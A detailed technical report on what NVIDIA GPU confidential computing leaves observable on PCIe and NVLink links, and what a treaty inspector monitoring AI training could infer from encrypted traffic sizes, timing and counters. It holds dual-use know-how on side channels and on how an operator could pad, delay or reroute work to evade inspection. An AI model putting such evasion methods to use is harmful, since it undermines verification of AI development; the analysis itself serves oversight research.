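# What GPU confidential computing leaves visible on PCIe and NVLink, and what a treaty inspector could use

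## GPU links, their encryption and what an inspector would see

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data secret while a machine computes on it, even from the people who run the machine. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or network, but the processor has to decrypt the data to work on it, and the server's administrators can then usually read it. Intel and AMD partly solved this with processors that can run a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the processor encrypts so that the rest of the server cannot read it. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run most large AI models, in 2023, starting with the Hopper generation and continuing with its successor, Blackwell.

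NVIDIA sells GPU confidential computing to customers with secrets to keep, but it would also affect inspections under a treaty limiting AI development. An inspector would have to check what a data center's GPUs were doing, and the operator would be unlikely to hand over model weights or user data to prove it. Encrypted traffic between chips still has a size, a time and a direction. Whether an inspector could learn anything from those, and trust it, depends on details that NVIDIA has only partly published. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the system together from scattered disclosures and from experiments on the GPU kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system and the only open-source component. For parts that the experiments could not reach, the paper offers speculation, labeled as such. NVIDIA's documents contain very little about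 sizes and timing in particular, so much about them has to be inferred from the design.

### One batch through an eight-GPU server

In a server where one CVM controls all eight GPUs and trains a language model, the training text comes in from a disk or network card, already cut into tokens (words or pieces of words, each stored as a number). The host (the server's processor with its operating system and hypervisor) carries this input, so the data's owner has to protect it on the way to the CVM by ordinary means such as disk or network encryption. Once the data is inside the CVM, the processor protects the memory that holds it.

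The GPU cannot read that memory either. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual route for sending data to the GPU. Software in the CVM encrypts the batch and places it in ordinary shared memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU's copy hardware fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices, then checks it, decrypts it and writes it to protected GPU memory, which is closed to outside access.

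The GPUs then compute on plaintext. They exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast link, through switch chips called NVSwitches. If each GPU works on a different part of the batch, all eight must add up their gradients (the corrections to the model's weights) after every step. This puts far more data on NVLink than on PCIe. A batch of tokens sent over PCIe may come to a few hundred kilobytes, while the gradients of a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, come to 16 gigabytes. Results also go back over PCIe, as occasional checkpoints of the weights in training or a small, steady stream of tokens when the model is answering users.

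Two restrictions make this traffic easier to locate than on an ordinary server. GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the processor, does not work in confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's release notes for its R580 driver (2025) and its later operations guide (2025). Data bound for another server would therefore have to pass through the CVM and cross PCIe, at least with 2025 software. According to the R580 notes, the eight-GPU Hopper mode also does not allow direct GPU-to-GPU transfers over PCIe, which leaves NVLink as the only direct path between those GPUs.

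### What AES-GCM hides

A transfer's payload is the data it carries, such as weights, tokens, gradients or commands. Metadata is everything one can observe without reading the payload: the size, time, direction and endpoints of each transfer, and the number of transfers. NVIDIA encrypts payloads with AES-GCM under a 256-bit key, and the way this cipher works explains why so much metadata remains visible.

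AES by itself scrambles a block of 16 bytes under a secret key. GCM uses it to produce a stream of random-looking bytes, by encrypting a counter that goes up by one for each block, and combines the stream with the message bit by bit. For block number *i*,

C*ᵢ* = P*ᵢ* ⊕ AES*ₖ*(IV, *i*)

where P is the plaintext, C the ciphertext, *k* the key, ⊕ the "exclusive or" operation and IV the initialization vector, a 96-bit value that changes with every message. If the last block of the message has only five bytes, the cipher uses five bytes of the stream and discards the rest. The ciphertext is therefore exactly as long as the plaintext. GCM adds an authentication tag, normally 16 bytes, with which the receiver detects any alteration. All this follows from the construction of the cipher; Nertney and Mandakolathur do not discuss length.

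If encryption used only a fixed key, the same message would produce the same ciphertext each time, and an attacker could learn something from the repeats. Changing the initialization vector (IV) for each message prevents this. It also prevents replay, because the receiver keeps its own count of messages and a copy sent a second time fails the receiver's check.

Suppose the CVM sends a GPU 8 sequences of 4,096 tokens, each token a four-byte number. The plaintext is 8 × 4,096 × 4 = 131,072 bytes, or 131,088 bytes with the 16-byte tag. If the CVM sends the same batch again, an observer records another 131,088 bytes that look unrelated to the first, so the observer cannot tell that the batch was repeated. If it then sends 8 sequences of 8,192 tokens, the observer records 262,160 bytes and can tell that the transfer has doubled, but not whether the sequences became longer or more numerous, since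 16 sequences of 4,096 tokens give the same figure. If the sender pads every batch to 1,048,576 bytes before encrypting, all of these transfers are 1,048,592 bytes and the observer cannot distinguish them by size.

PCIe splits a transfer into packets. At 256 bytes of payload each, the first batch would cross the link in 513 packets, mixed in with packets from other transfers. Anyone measuring at the link has to reassemble the transfers before doing this arithmetic.

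### Which mode encrypts which link

"Confidential mode" on an NVIDIA server can mean four different arrangements, and they differ most on NVLink.

| Mode | GPUs in one CVM | Processor to GPU, over PCIe | GPU to GPU, over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One | Encrypted, through the bounce buffer | No traffic; transfers between GPUs are unsupported |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | All eight, plus four NVSwitches | Encrypted, through the bounce buffer | Plaintext |
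| Blackwell, single GPU | One | Encrypted, through the bounce buffer; encryption in the link itself is an alternative on compatible systems | No traffic; transfers between GPUs are unsupported |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU | Up to eight | As for Blackwell, single GPU | Encrypted |

Protected PCIe, in the second row, is unusual because it trusts NVLink and sends plaintext over it, a change to the security model that NVIDIA explains in its introduction to the software that verifies the mode. Without that change, NVLink in an eight-GPU confidential server would lie outside the trust boundary, and Hopper GPUs would have to pass every transfer through their copy hardware for encryption, which would slow the transfers. When NVIDIA announced the mode's general availability on H100 and H200 servers, it listed the removal of NVLink encryption as a performance improvement.

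Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink itself, which runs at close to line speed according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Nertney and Mandakolathur described the Blackwell multi-GPU mode in August 2025, but the R580 release notes from that month listed only single-GPU operation for Blackwell and called the limit of one GPU per CVM temporary. A user in the forum thread later reported eight B200 GPUs working with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. By 2026 NVIDIA officially supported the mode. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists support for up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption on NVIDIA's B200 and B300 servers, and the *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's confidential-container software list both models for single-GPU and multi-GPU use. According to the same notes, the operator must set every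 GPU in the server to confidential mode, and must assign them all to a single CVM for multi-GPU use.

The link-level alternative in the table combines IDE, the PCIe standard's hardware packet encryption, with TDISP, the protocol a CVM uses to accept a device as trusted. Its status in 2025 is unclear. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option on Blackwell in one place and as a future feature in another, and the R580 notes list only the bounce buffer.

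For an inspector, then, "a Blackwell server in confidential mode" would be too loose a description. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* ties the modes to particular combinations of GPU, boot firmware and driver, and a record of an inspected server would need all of these. An operator might also prefer to leave the feature off, though speed is a weaker excuse than it used to be. In NVIDIA's own test of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs, confidential mode cost between 1.0% and 7.5% of throughput, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts. (The headline figure of 98% of normal performance is the favorable end of that range.)

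### Where an observer can stand

The metadata available varies so much with the observer's location that "traffic monitoring" means little unless that location is specified.

One place an inspector could observe traffic is the wire, using a tap, a device that copies or measures the signals on a link. This is established technology on PCIe, where engineers use bus analyzers to debug new chips and test compliance. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat such an analyzer as the easiest attack to picture. With the bounce buffer in use, the payload on the wire is ciphertext. The packet headers, which contain the addresses, lengths and direction of each transfer, should remain readable. This is an inference from the fact that the data is encrypted before it enters a packet. Link-level encryption (IDE) would not change this much, because it encrypts a packet's payload and leaves the header readable, apart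 from some fields that an optional feature can hide. A tap also gives the finest timing.

NVLink is much harder to tap. According to a reply in another NVIDIA forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attacker could compromise the unencrypted traffic between Hopper GPUs, but would face several obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so an analyzer may be difficult to obtain. Inserting one would probably mean modifying the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the user could notice. The reply gives no measurements to support these points, and the board modification and signal disturbance would matter much less if the operator had agreed to the tap and the manufacturer had built in a place for it.

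Encryption also affects what inspection equipment operators would agree to. On a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode, an NVLink tap would expose gradients, activations and perhaps weights, and no operator with valuable models would accept one that copied whole packets. On Blackwell the same tap would capture ciphertext, which still carries some risk for the operator. According to the R580 notes, someone with physical or administrator access can passively capture ciphertext and try to break it or the key, and Protected PCIe mode gets new keys only when the user restarts the CVM. A device that kept only packet lengths and times would avoid the objection, provided the operator could verify that it discarded the rest.

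An inspector could also observe from the host's software. The bounce buffer lies in memory that, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, "anyone in the system can gain access to". The hypervisor can record when encrypted data appears there and how much. It can also measure the CVM's disk and network traffic, because it carries both. It can observe little of the GPU itself. NVIDIA's operations guide advises against installing the GPU driver on the host, where a stub driver normally holds the device ready for the CVM, and notes that firewalls block profiling tools. The host also cannot observe individual NVLink transfers, because they never enter its memory. On the eight-GPU server above, host software could measure the few hundred kilobytes of tokens but not the 16 gigabytes of gradients.

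Counters in the switches and the management hardware might fill that gap, though in much less detail. A counter gives a total, such as the bytes that have passed through a port, so somebody has to read it repeatedly to get even a rough picture of traffic over time. Who can read the NVLink switches' counters seems to depend on the GPU generation. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, the CVM receives the four NVSwitches along with the GPUs, so the host should no longer control the switches. On multi-GPU Blackwell servers, the administrator installs the fabric manager (NVIDIA's software for configuring the switches) on the host, according to setup notes from Targon, a third-party provider. The host may therefore be able to read any traffic counts that the switches keep, though that is a guess based on where the software is installed.

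NVIDIA has deliberately limited the information available for managing the GPU. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, and in confidential mode the GPU gives it only general information about the card's health. NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal the device's behavior. A development mode, intended for debugging, keeps the encryption but leaves the counters readable. Those readings might interest an inspector, but the driver's users get them from inside the CVM.

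### The threat model and its reversal

NVIDIA's design assumes two parties. A tenant owns the data and the code in the CVM; a host owns the server and may be hostile. The aim is that the host can neither read nor alter what the tenant runs, and that a device inserted on the PCIe or memory bus cannot leak it. Nertney and Mandakolathur put these attacks in scope:

- software attacks, and the rollback of software to older versions
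- basic physical attacks
- attacks on the cryptography
- rollback and replay of data

The two authors treat sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service as out of scope. Traffic analysis, which means inferring what someone is doing from the size and timing of encrypted messages, is on neither the in-scope nor the out-of-scope list. Their discussion of side channels covers the management controller, debugging ports and performance counters. Their treatment of repeated messages shows that they recognize patterns can leak, but they don't claim that transfer sizes are protected.

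In a treaty inspection, the operator may own the server, run the hypervisor and write the training code inside the CVM, making it both host and tenant. NVIDIA markets a similar arrangement as Confidential Bare-Metal, in which an AI lab operates and verifies dedicated infrastructure itself and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. The inspector would be in roughly the same position as that provider, seeing ciphertext from outside. No NVIDIA document describes an inspection, so the consequences are inferences, though fairly direct ones.

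When a confidential virtual machine (CVM) starts, its driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared session key that the hypervisor cannot reach. If the operator under inspection controls the CVM, they can reach the key without the hypervisor, so the encryption hides the payload from the inspector but not from the operator.

An operator who controls the CVM also controls the traffic. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* instrumented the open-source kernel module to study the system, and an operator could modify the same code to pad, delay or split transfers, or to send useless data. These messages would all carry valid authentication tags, because a tag proves only that a key holder made the message and that nobody changed it afterwards. Ordinary application code could do much of this without touching the driver. Whether an inspector could catch a modified driver depends on attestation,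 the signed report by which a device or a CVM proves its identity, firmware and settings.

Some protections do not depend on who the tenant is. According to NVIDIA, each GPU has a private signing key that is fused in at manufacture and never exposed to software, firmware or the host system, and the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. An operator would have to defeat these protections just as an outsider would. But NVIDIA's scope excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, and a state-backed operator is well placed to carry out both. It can keep the GPUs in its own building for years and take some of them apart. Denial of service requires no skill, since the operator can cut the power or move the job to an unmonitored server.

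## Transfers between processor and GPU through the bounce buffer

Several kinds of traffic pass through shared memory on the way to and from a GPU, and they leak different information, though NVIDIA's documents present the bounce buffer as one mechanism. Program data (weights, tokens, results) makes up most of the bytes, while many of the messages are driver commands, page moves, fault reports and completion signals. Researchers have analyzed these smaller messages in some detail. For program data, they have mostly had to measure transfer speeds because NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the software that moves it.

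The most thorough study is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. It is the conference version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They identified six data paths across PCIe and 44 keys that protect them. They worked on a Hopper GPU, but they note that with NVIDIA's driver 590, Blackwell GPUs too could exchange encrypted data with the processor only through staging buffers.

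### A copy to the GPU, a copy back and a kernel launch

The batch of 131,072 bytes from the earlier example passes through the bounce buffer on its way to protected GPU memory. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft conference talk, outlines which component does what, and later work fills in some of the detail. The copy begins when a program in the CVM calls the ordinary copy function of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for its GPUs. NVIDIA's driver then encrypts the batch on the processor, using the session key for this direction and the next initialization vector (IV) in the count. A copy engine, one of the GPU's units for moving data, fetches the ciphertext by direct memory access (DMA), without the processor handling each byte, and decrypts it on arrival.

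To copy a result back, the copy engine encrypts it under a different key and writes it across PCIe to the bounce buffer. The driver then decrypts it into the CVM's private memory. The GPU must also signal to the driver that the job is done, which it does with a semaphore, a small value in memory that one side changes and the other checks. A single copy can therefore produce a command and a completion signal as well as the data.

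An H100 presents eight copy engines to software. Gu and colleagues found that each engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's drivers. Work queues on the same engine share these keys, but each queue keeps its own IV count, so a ciphertext is valid at only one position in one queue's sequence.

An observer on the host would first have to find the buffer. NVIDIA's driver manages buffers for the GPU separately from the general pool of bounce buffers that Linux keeps for CVMs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the general pool on a server with B200 GPUs and found only virtual disk and network traffic. The separation would make GPU traffic easier to tell from other traffic once the observer knew where the driver had put its buffers.

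The program also has to launch kernels, the functions that run on the GPU (unrelated to the operating system's kernel). One step of training or inference may launch hundreds of them. On an ordinary server, the driver writes the launch commands into a queue in system memory, and the GPU reads them from there. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in confidential mode, both the commands and the kernels cross PCIe encrypted, through a bounce buffer. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud call this route "Secure Work Launch" in their slides but give little more detail.

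Researchers disagree about how kernel launches reach the GPU. Asad and Grunseid say launches go through the encrypted message channel to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a microcontroller that initializes the GPU and manages its resources. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA's closed-source driver handles launches by itself, out of view of the open-source kernel module. They suppose that it encrypts the GPU kernel's arguments and launch settings, and that a second microcontroller, the Secure Processor (SEC2), fetches and decrypts them. The difference would matter to an observer because messages to the GSP have readable headers, so the host could count launches sent that way by reading a number in the headers. Gu and colleagues' account seems better supported, since they intercepted the kernel driver's messages to the GSP, while Asad and Grunseid relied on system-call traces and timings. But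 the two teams used different GPU generations and drivers, so both could be right about their own machine.

The time a launch takes is better established. On one B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. With eight GPUs in one confidential group, each launch took about 31 microseconds. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports a similar ratio on the newer B300, where launches took 7.4 microseconds in ordinary mode and 26 in confidential mode. On Hopper, launches took about twice as long in confidential mode.

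Software can avoid most of these launches by using a CUDA graph, which records a fixed sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that imitates one step of text generation with about 181 launches. The step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in ordinary mode when the launches were sent one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when the whole step was in one graph. An observer who managed to count launch commands would get very different numbers for the same computation, depending on whether the software used a graph.

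### Gu and colleagues' six data paths

The test server had two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100 GPUs. Its confidential mode did not support several GPUs at once, so Gu and colleagues gave each CVM a single GPU. They tested two CVMs, one running Red Hat Linux with NVIDIA's driver 550 and the other running Ubuntu with driver 570. They added recording code to the driver's two open-source parts, which manage the GPU and its shared memory. The CUDA software is closed, so they recorded its calls to the OpenSSL encryption library by replacing that library with a modified version.

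All 44 keys derive from one secret that the driver and the GSP agree on at startup. The copy engines have 32. The GSP has six: two for messages, two for memory transfers and two for fault reports. SEC2 also has six, three for encrypting data sent to it and three for signing commands. SEC2 can decrypt and verify but cannot encrypt, so there is no key for data coming back from it. Several of the leaks come from this limitation.

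| Data path | What it carries | Encrypted | Readable from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to and from the GSP | Driver commands, status replies, events | Contents | Address table; read and write pointers; sequence numbers; element counts |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The driver's own small reads and writes of protected GPU memory | Data | No plaintext found; duration varies with size |
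| Fault reports | Invalid or failed memory accesses on the GPU | Reports | Pointer that moves with each new report |
| Unified memory | Page moves and address-table updates | Working commands and their completion signals | Setup commands (signed); SEC2's queue pointers and semaphores |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | Nothing | Commands (signed); authentication tags; semaphores |
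| CUDA | Program data, GPU kernels, launches | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The GSP messages offer the clearest evidence, because Gu and colleagues read them from outside the CVM. The driver and the GSP exchange messages through two queues in shared memory, one for commands and one for replies. A table of 129 addresses gives the location of both queues. Its first entry is the table's own address, so an observer on the host can find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address. The observer can then use the table to reach every message in the queues.

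The team did this from the hypervisor, and their conference slides show the result. The queue header shows 63 slots of 4,096 bytes each, with the write pointer at 30 and the read pointer at 35. One message header has a sequence number of 2,186 and an element count of 1. Everything after the header is ciphertext. If the sequence number goes up by one per message, as its name suggests, an observer can read it twice to count the messages the driver sent in between.

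The element count is probably the number of slots that the message fills. Most messages need only one. Gu and colleagues report that a count above one identifies the command type with high accuracy, but they don't publish a figure. To check what they intercepted, they had decoded 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. The host can also alter the read and write pointers, which could make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands, so trusting these fields requires trusting whoever runs the host.

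For the other paths, the study mostly infers exposure from where the driver puts each structure. For example, in confidential mode the GPU logs its memory faults inside protected memory, and the GSP encrypts each report and copies it to one of two buffers in shared memory. The host cannot read the report, but it can use one of the few GPU registers that remain open to read a pointer that advances when a new report arrives. Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low because faults are rare. Faults may be more common in programs that rely on unified memory, where a fault can be the normal way for the GPU to request a page.

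Unified memory gives the processor and the GPU a single set of addresses and moves pages between them automatically. In its confidential version, the driver first uses a channel to SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of working channels. The setup commands are signed but readable, which does little harm because they are always the same and contain no secrets. The driver then encrypts each job's commands and puts them in shared memory. A fixed routine on the GPU decrypts them into protected memory and runs them. The working channels' queues and pointers are in protected memory, and their semaphores are encrypted. The host can presumably still count the blocks of ciphertext as they appear. It can also tamper with SEC2's unprotected queue pointers, though the signatures should prevent SEC2 from running a forged command.

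Memory scrubbing leaks the most content. When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends SEC2 signed but unencrypted commands to overwrite that memory. The driver splits a large area into chunks, and SEC2 changes an unprotected semaphore after each one. Each command has to include the location and size of the memory to overwrite, so the host could probably add up how much GPU memory a program has released. This is an inference from the command format, and Gu and colleagues do not attempt it. The total would reveal little about a program that keeps its memory for the whole run. The leak may also be temporary, because newer drivers create a key for encrypting scrubbing data. They do not use it yet, but Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA intends to.

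The sixth path, CUDA, carries nearly everything an inspector would care about. The team wrote a small program that allocated GPU memory, copied data and launched kernels, and recorded what they could. They found that CUDA obtains keys for both SEC2 and the copy engines, but they could not follow what it did with them, so they marked this path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They call their account of how CUDA protects data, kernels, arguments, launch settings and queues "reasoned speculation" about what a secure design would need. An inspector therefore cannot infer from the plaintext headers in the GSP queues that bulk copies have readable headers too.

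### The timing test

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the duration of a memory transfer through the GSP reveals its size. To read protected memory this way, the driver sends the GSP a request, the GSP encrypts the data and copies it to a staging buffer, and the driver fetches and decrypts it. Writes work in reverse. The team recorded all 4,394 such transfers over the full life of one CVM (453 reads and 3,941 writes), which ranged from 8 to 4,096 bytes.

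The times fell into two clusters. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took almost the same time regardless of size, because the fixed overhead of the request dominated. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took significantly longer. The study plots the times but does not state how often an observer would confuse the two groups. It recommends that NVIDIA make all requests take equally long or add random delays.

Gu and colleagues took these timings inside the driver, which runs in the CVM. An observer on the host would have to time the interval between the request appearing in one queue and the reply appearing in the other. Both events are visible in principle, and Gu and colleagues describe the signal as observable through the message channel, but they did not try to observe it from the host. The host's own delays would add an unknown amount of error.

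An inspector would learn little from even a perfect reading of the timing, because it only distinguishes a full page from a few bytes, on a path that carries the driver's housekeeping traffic. If all 4,394 transfers had been 4,096 bytes, they would have totaled 18 megabytes over the life of the CVM, about a thousandth of the 16 gigabytes of gradients in the earlier example. A host that can read the staging buffer might also see how much ciphertext has changed, in which case it would not need the timing.

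According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA tries to avoid timing side channels in confidential mode by restricting the fine-grained timers that programs use on the GPU. This limits code running inside the CVM but would not affect a clock attached to the link.

### Chunks and buffer reuse in bulk copies

The best evidence of how the driver divides a large copy is Asad and Grunseid's trace of decryption calls. While the GPU sent back 8.25 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes), they counted 17,505 calls covering 8.44 GiB, an average of about 517 kilobytes per call. They say this average matches the size of the bounce buffer. A buffer of 524,288 bytes would fit, since 8.25 GiB divides into exactly 16,896 chunks of that size. The extra calls presumably belong to other traffic.

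At that chunk size, the 131,072-byte batch would cross in one chunk, and the 16 gigabytes of weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 30,500 chunks. An observer could find the size of a large copy to within half a megabyte by counting full chunks, and the exact size by adding the length of the last chunk, unless the driver pads it. No published measurement shows whether it does.

Chunking implies that the driver reuses the same buffers, so an observer on the host who checks a buffer only occasionally will miss most of the copy. At 10 gigabytes per second, a buffer of 524,288 bytes fills every 52 microseconds, so the observer would have to check about 20,000 times a second to catch each refill. Encryption helps the observer tell refills apart, because the changing IV makes each one look different from the last. A tap on the PCIe link would not miss refills, because every packet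 passes it.

Whether software reuses its own memory also seems to affect how long small copies take. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) profiled vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, on a B300. A copy into memory that the program had already allocated took 31 microseconds in confidential mode, against 25 in ordinary mode. When the program allocated new memory for each copy, the average was 1,389 microseconds in confidential mode, against 32 in ordinary mode. A patch that kept the memory and reused it brought no improvement, so allocation alone can't explain the slowdown.

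### How fast data can cross

In ordinary mode, a copy to a recent GPU runs at about 55 gigabytes per second. Confidential mode cuts this to roughly a fifth on both Hopper and Blackwell, at least for a single context (a program's session with the GPU).

| GPU and type of copy | Ordinary mode (GB/s) | Confidential mode (GB/s) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (Hopper), to the GPU, one context | 55.3 | 10.0 | Yin and Wang |
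| B200, to the GPU, one context | Not given for this test | 10.2 | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300, to the GPU, one context | 55.5 | 11.3 | Yin and Wang |
| B300, from the GPU, one context | 57.4 | 12.1 | Yin and Wang |
| B300, to the GPU, several processes | 55.6 | 34.2 | Yin and Wang |
| B300, from the GPU, several processes | 57.4 | 40.0 | Yin and Wang |
| B300, to the GPU, from pinned memory | 55.7 | 4–11 | Verma and Drean |
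| B300, to the GPU, from ordinary memory | 19.2 | 15.0 | Verma and Drean |

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. All three teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and Yin and Wang describe their B300 results as single runs made during limited access. Elsewhere in their paper, Asad and Grunseid report 3.5 gigabytes per second for copies to a B200 and don't explain the difference. Still, the teams agree on about 10 to 12 gigabytes per second for the usual case.

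Asad and Grunseid attribute this ceiling to the processor. In the current driver, only one core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. On their server, a core could encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-GCM, and the copies reached about 72% of that speed. Using more threads slowed the copies. With 16 threads, copies to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. They conclude that encryption can be sped up only by spreading the work across GPUs.

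Yin and Wang's results suggest that this is too strict. They also gained nothing from more parallel work within one context, but adding contexts raised the total to at least three times the usual figure, so the ceiling seems to apply to each context. They quote NVIDIA guidance that limits the number of contexts because the GPU supports a limited number of secure copy channels.

Yin and Wang also tested how much cipher speed matters. Switching off the processor's AES instructions cut combined traffic in both directions from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second, which shows that the processor's encryption is a necessary part of every copy. Switching off only the widest versions of those instructions cut traffic by 3.4%. They conclude that the secure channels and the setup for each copy limit the system more than the cipher does. But one context could not reach 40.4 gigabytes per second in their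 other tests, so this result is probably weak evidence about the single-context case, where one busy core may well be the limit.

Transfer speed also depends on the kind of memory a program copies from. Programmers normally use pinned memory, which is faster because the operating system locks it in place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly. Verma and Drean found that pinned memory is slower in confidential mode, reaching at most 11 gigabytes per second, while ordinary memory reaches 15. They guess that NVIDIA has not optimized transfers from pinned memory.

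An inspector could use the ceiling as a crude check. A flow of 50 gigabytes per second to one GPU would be faster than any published result for the bounce buffer, which would suggest that the operator had turned confidential mode off or found a different route. A slow flow would not show whether confidential mode was on, because the operator can send data slowly in either mode. The ceiling also applies to traffic that must leave the server through the CVM. At 12.1 gigabytes per second, the 16 gigabytes of gradients would take 1.3 seconds to leave a GPU.

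For small copies, setup takes most of the time. Asad and Grunseid's speeds imply that a copy takes about 31 microseconds for 4 kilobytes, 35 for 64 kilobytes, 53 for 256 kilobytes and 145 for a megabyte. An observer who knew only how long a copy lasted could therefore distinguish a megabyte from 64 kilobytes, but would have difficulty distinguishing 64 kilobytes from 4. Estimates of the setup time vary too much to correct for it. Yin and Wang estimate about 330 microseconds per copy to the GPU, yet they measured only 40 for an entire 32-byte copy from the GPU.

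Confidential mode makes copies easier to tell apart in one respect, because copies within one context seem to cross one after another. On an ordinary GPU, a program can gain some speed by overlapping copies in several parallel streams. Yin and Wang found no such gain in confidential mode, where a 32-byte copy back from the GPU took 40 microseconds with one stream and 39 with sixteen. Copies can overlap again if a program opens several contexts.

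The published speeds and times were measured by software on the machines themselves, so they reflect the performance a program gets and don't establish what a tap would record. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) attributed most of Hopper's slowdown to copies between processor and GPU. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical language-model queries. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) still lists PCIe transfer time and copy overhead among the things to measure.

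### Traffic from serving software

A server that answers users makes its largest copies when it loads the model. Yin and Wang loaded a 120-billion-parameter model (59 GiB) onto a B300. The standard loader took 287 seconds, averaging 0.22 gigabytes per second. A loader that spread the work over eight contexts prepared in advance took 8.4 seconds, averaging about 7.6 gigabytes per second.

Once the model is running, very little data passes between the processor and the GPU. With 128 requests in progress, the GPU returned about 512 bytes of chosen tokens after each step, or four bytes per request, and vLLM sent it six small copies of index data per step. The serving software can change the timing of these transfers. On an ordinary server, the program requests the tokens and keeps working while they arrive, but in confidential mode it has to wait for them, and the GPU may sit idle until the next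 step. Verma and Drean report that two other serving programs, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, avoid this with changes made by NVIDIA that move the waiting to a separate thread. Their gaps between steps should therefore be shorter than vLLM's for the same model and requests.

The other large source of traffic is the key-value cache, in which a language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read. When GPU memory runs short, the server can move parts of the cache to system memory and restore them later. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, each request restored 1.1 GiB. In another, on a smaller Blackwell GPU, they configured vLLM to save only parts of the cache it had seen at least twice. This reduced the data sent from the GPU to system memory from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 megabytes.

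*PipeLLM* (2024) speeds up this swapping on the H100 by encrypting data before the GPU needs it, so that encryption no longer delays the transfer. Because the IV count ties each block to its place in the sequence, a block encrypted as the seventh cannot be sent as the eighth, so PipeLLM has to predict which data the GPU will request and in exactly what order. This can help only if swapping is fairly regular, which suggests that an observer might also find regularities in it. However, PipeLLM could mislead an observer on the host. If the software places ciphertext in shared memory early, the host would record a transfer before the GPU had requested the data, whereas a tap on the link would still record when the data crossed.

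## Encryption built into the PCIe link

IDE encrypts the PCIe link, and TDISP is the PCIe standard's protocol for trusting a device. Together they could let a GPU read a CVM's private memory directly. The driver would no longer need to stage ciphertext in shared memory, so the host would lose its best view of the traffic. A tap on the link would still reveal nearly everything it does now, and might reveal more, because the addresses sent would be those of the data itself rather than of the shared memory.

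### What a PCIe packet contains

Suppose the GPU fetches the earlier batch of 131,072 bytes straight from the CVM's memory. Its copy engine sends memory read requests, which consist of a header without a payload. Each asks for, say, 512 bytes at a given address. The processor answers with completions, which carry the data, here 256 bytes at a time. The batch then takes 256 requests in one direction and 512 completions in the other. (To send results back, the GPU uses memory writes, which have both an address and a payload and get no reply.)

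Every header gives the packet's type and its length in units of four bytes. A request also has a requester ID, which identifies the device that sent it, and a tag, which distinguishes it from the device's other open requests. Intel's documentation for one of its PCIe design blocks treats the two as a single transaction ID. Completions repeat this ID so the requester can match the data to the request. An observer can also use the ID to match data to requests, and can time the processor's response to each read.

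IDE adds a prefix and a 96-bit authentication code. The cipher is again AES-GCM, but the hardware applies it to packets rather than whole copies. Manocha's *Overcoming Verification Hurdles in IDE and TDISP Systems* (2025) shows that only the payload and a checksum of the plaintext are encrypted. The authentication code also covers the header, so the receiver can detect tampering, but anyone on the link can read the header. Makaram and Harriman's *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (2021) describes the same division for CXL, a related standard whose input-output traffic follows PCIe's IDE rules.

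| Part of the packet | What it reveals | Under IDE | With partial header encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDE prefix | Encrypted stream, current key set, mark for trusted traffic | Readable | Readable |
| Type | Read, write, completion or message | Readable | Readable |
| Length | Amount of data, in units of four bytes | Readable | Readable |
| Requester ID and tag | Which device asked, and which request this is | Readable | Readable |
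| Byte enables | Which bytes count in the first and last unit | Readable | Encrypted in most memory requests |
| Address | Where the data is | Readable | Lower bits encrypted |
| Payload | The data | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Sequence number and link checksum | Order of packets on this link | Outside IDE | Outside IDE |

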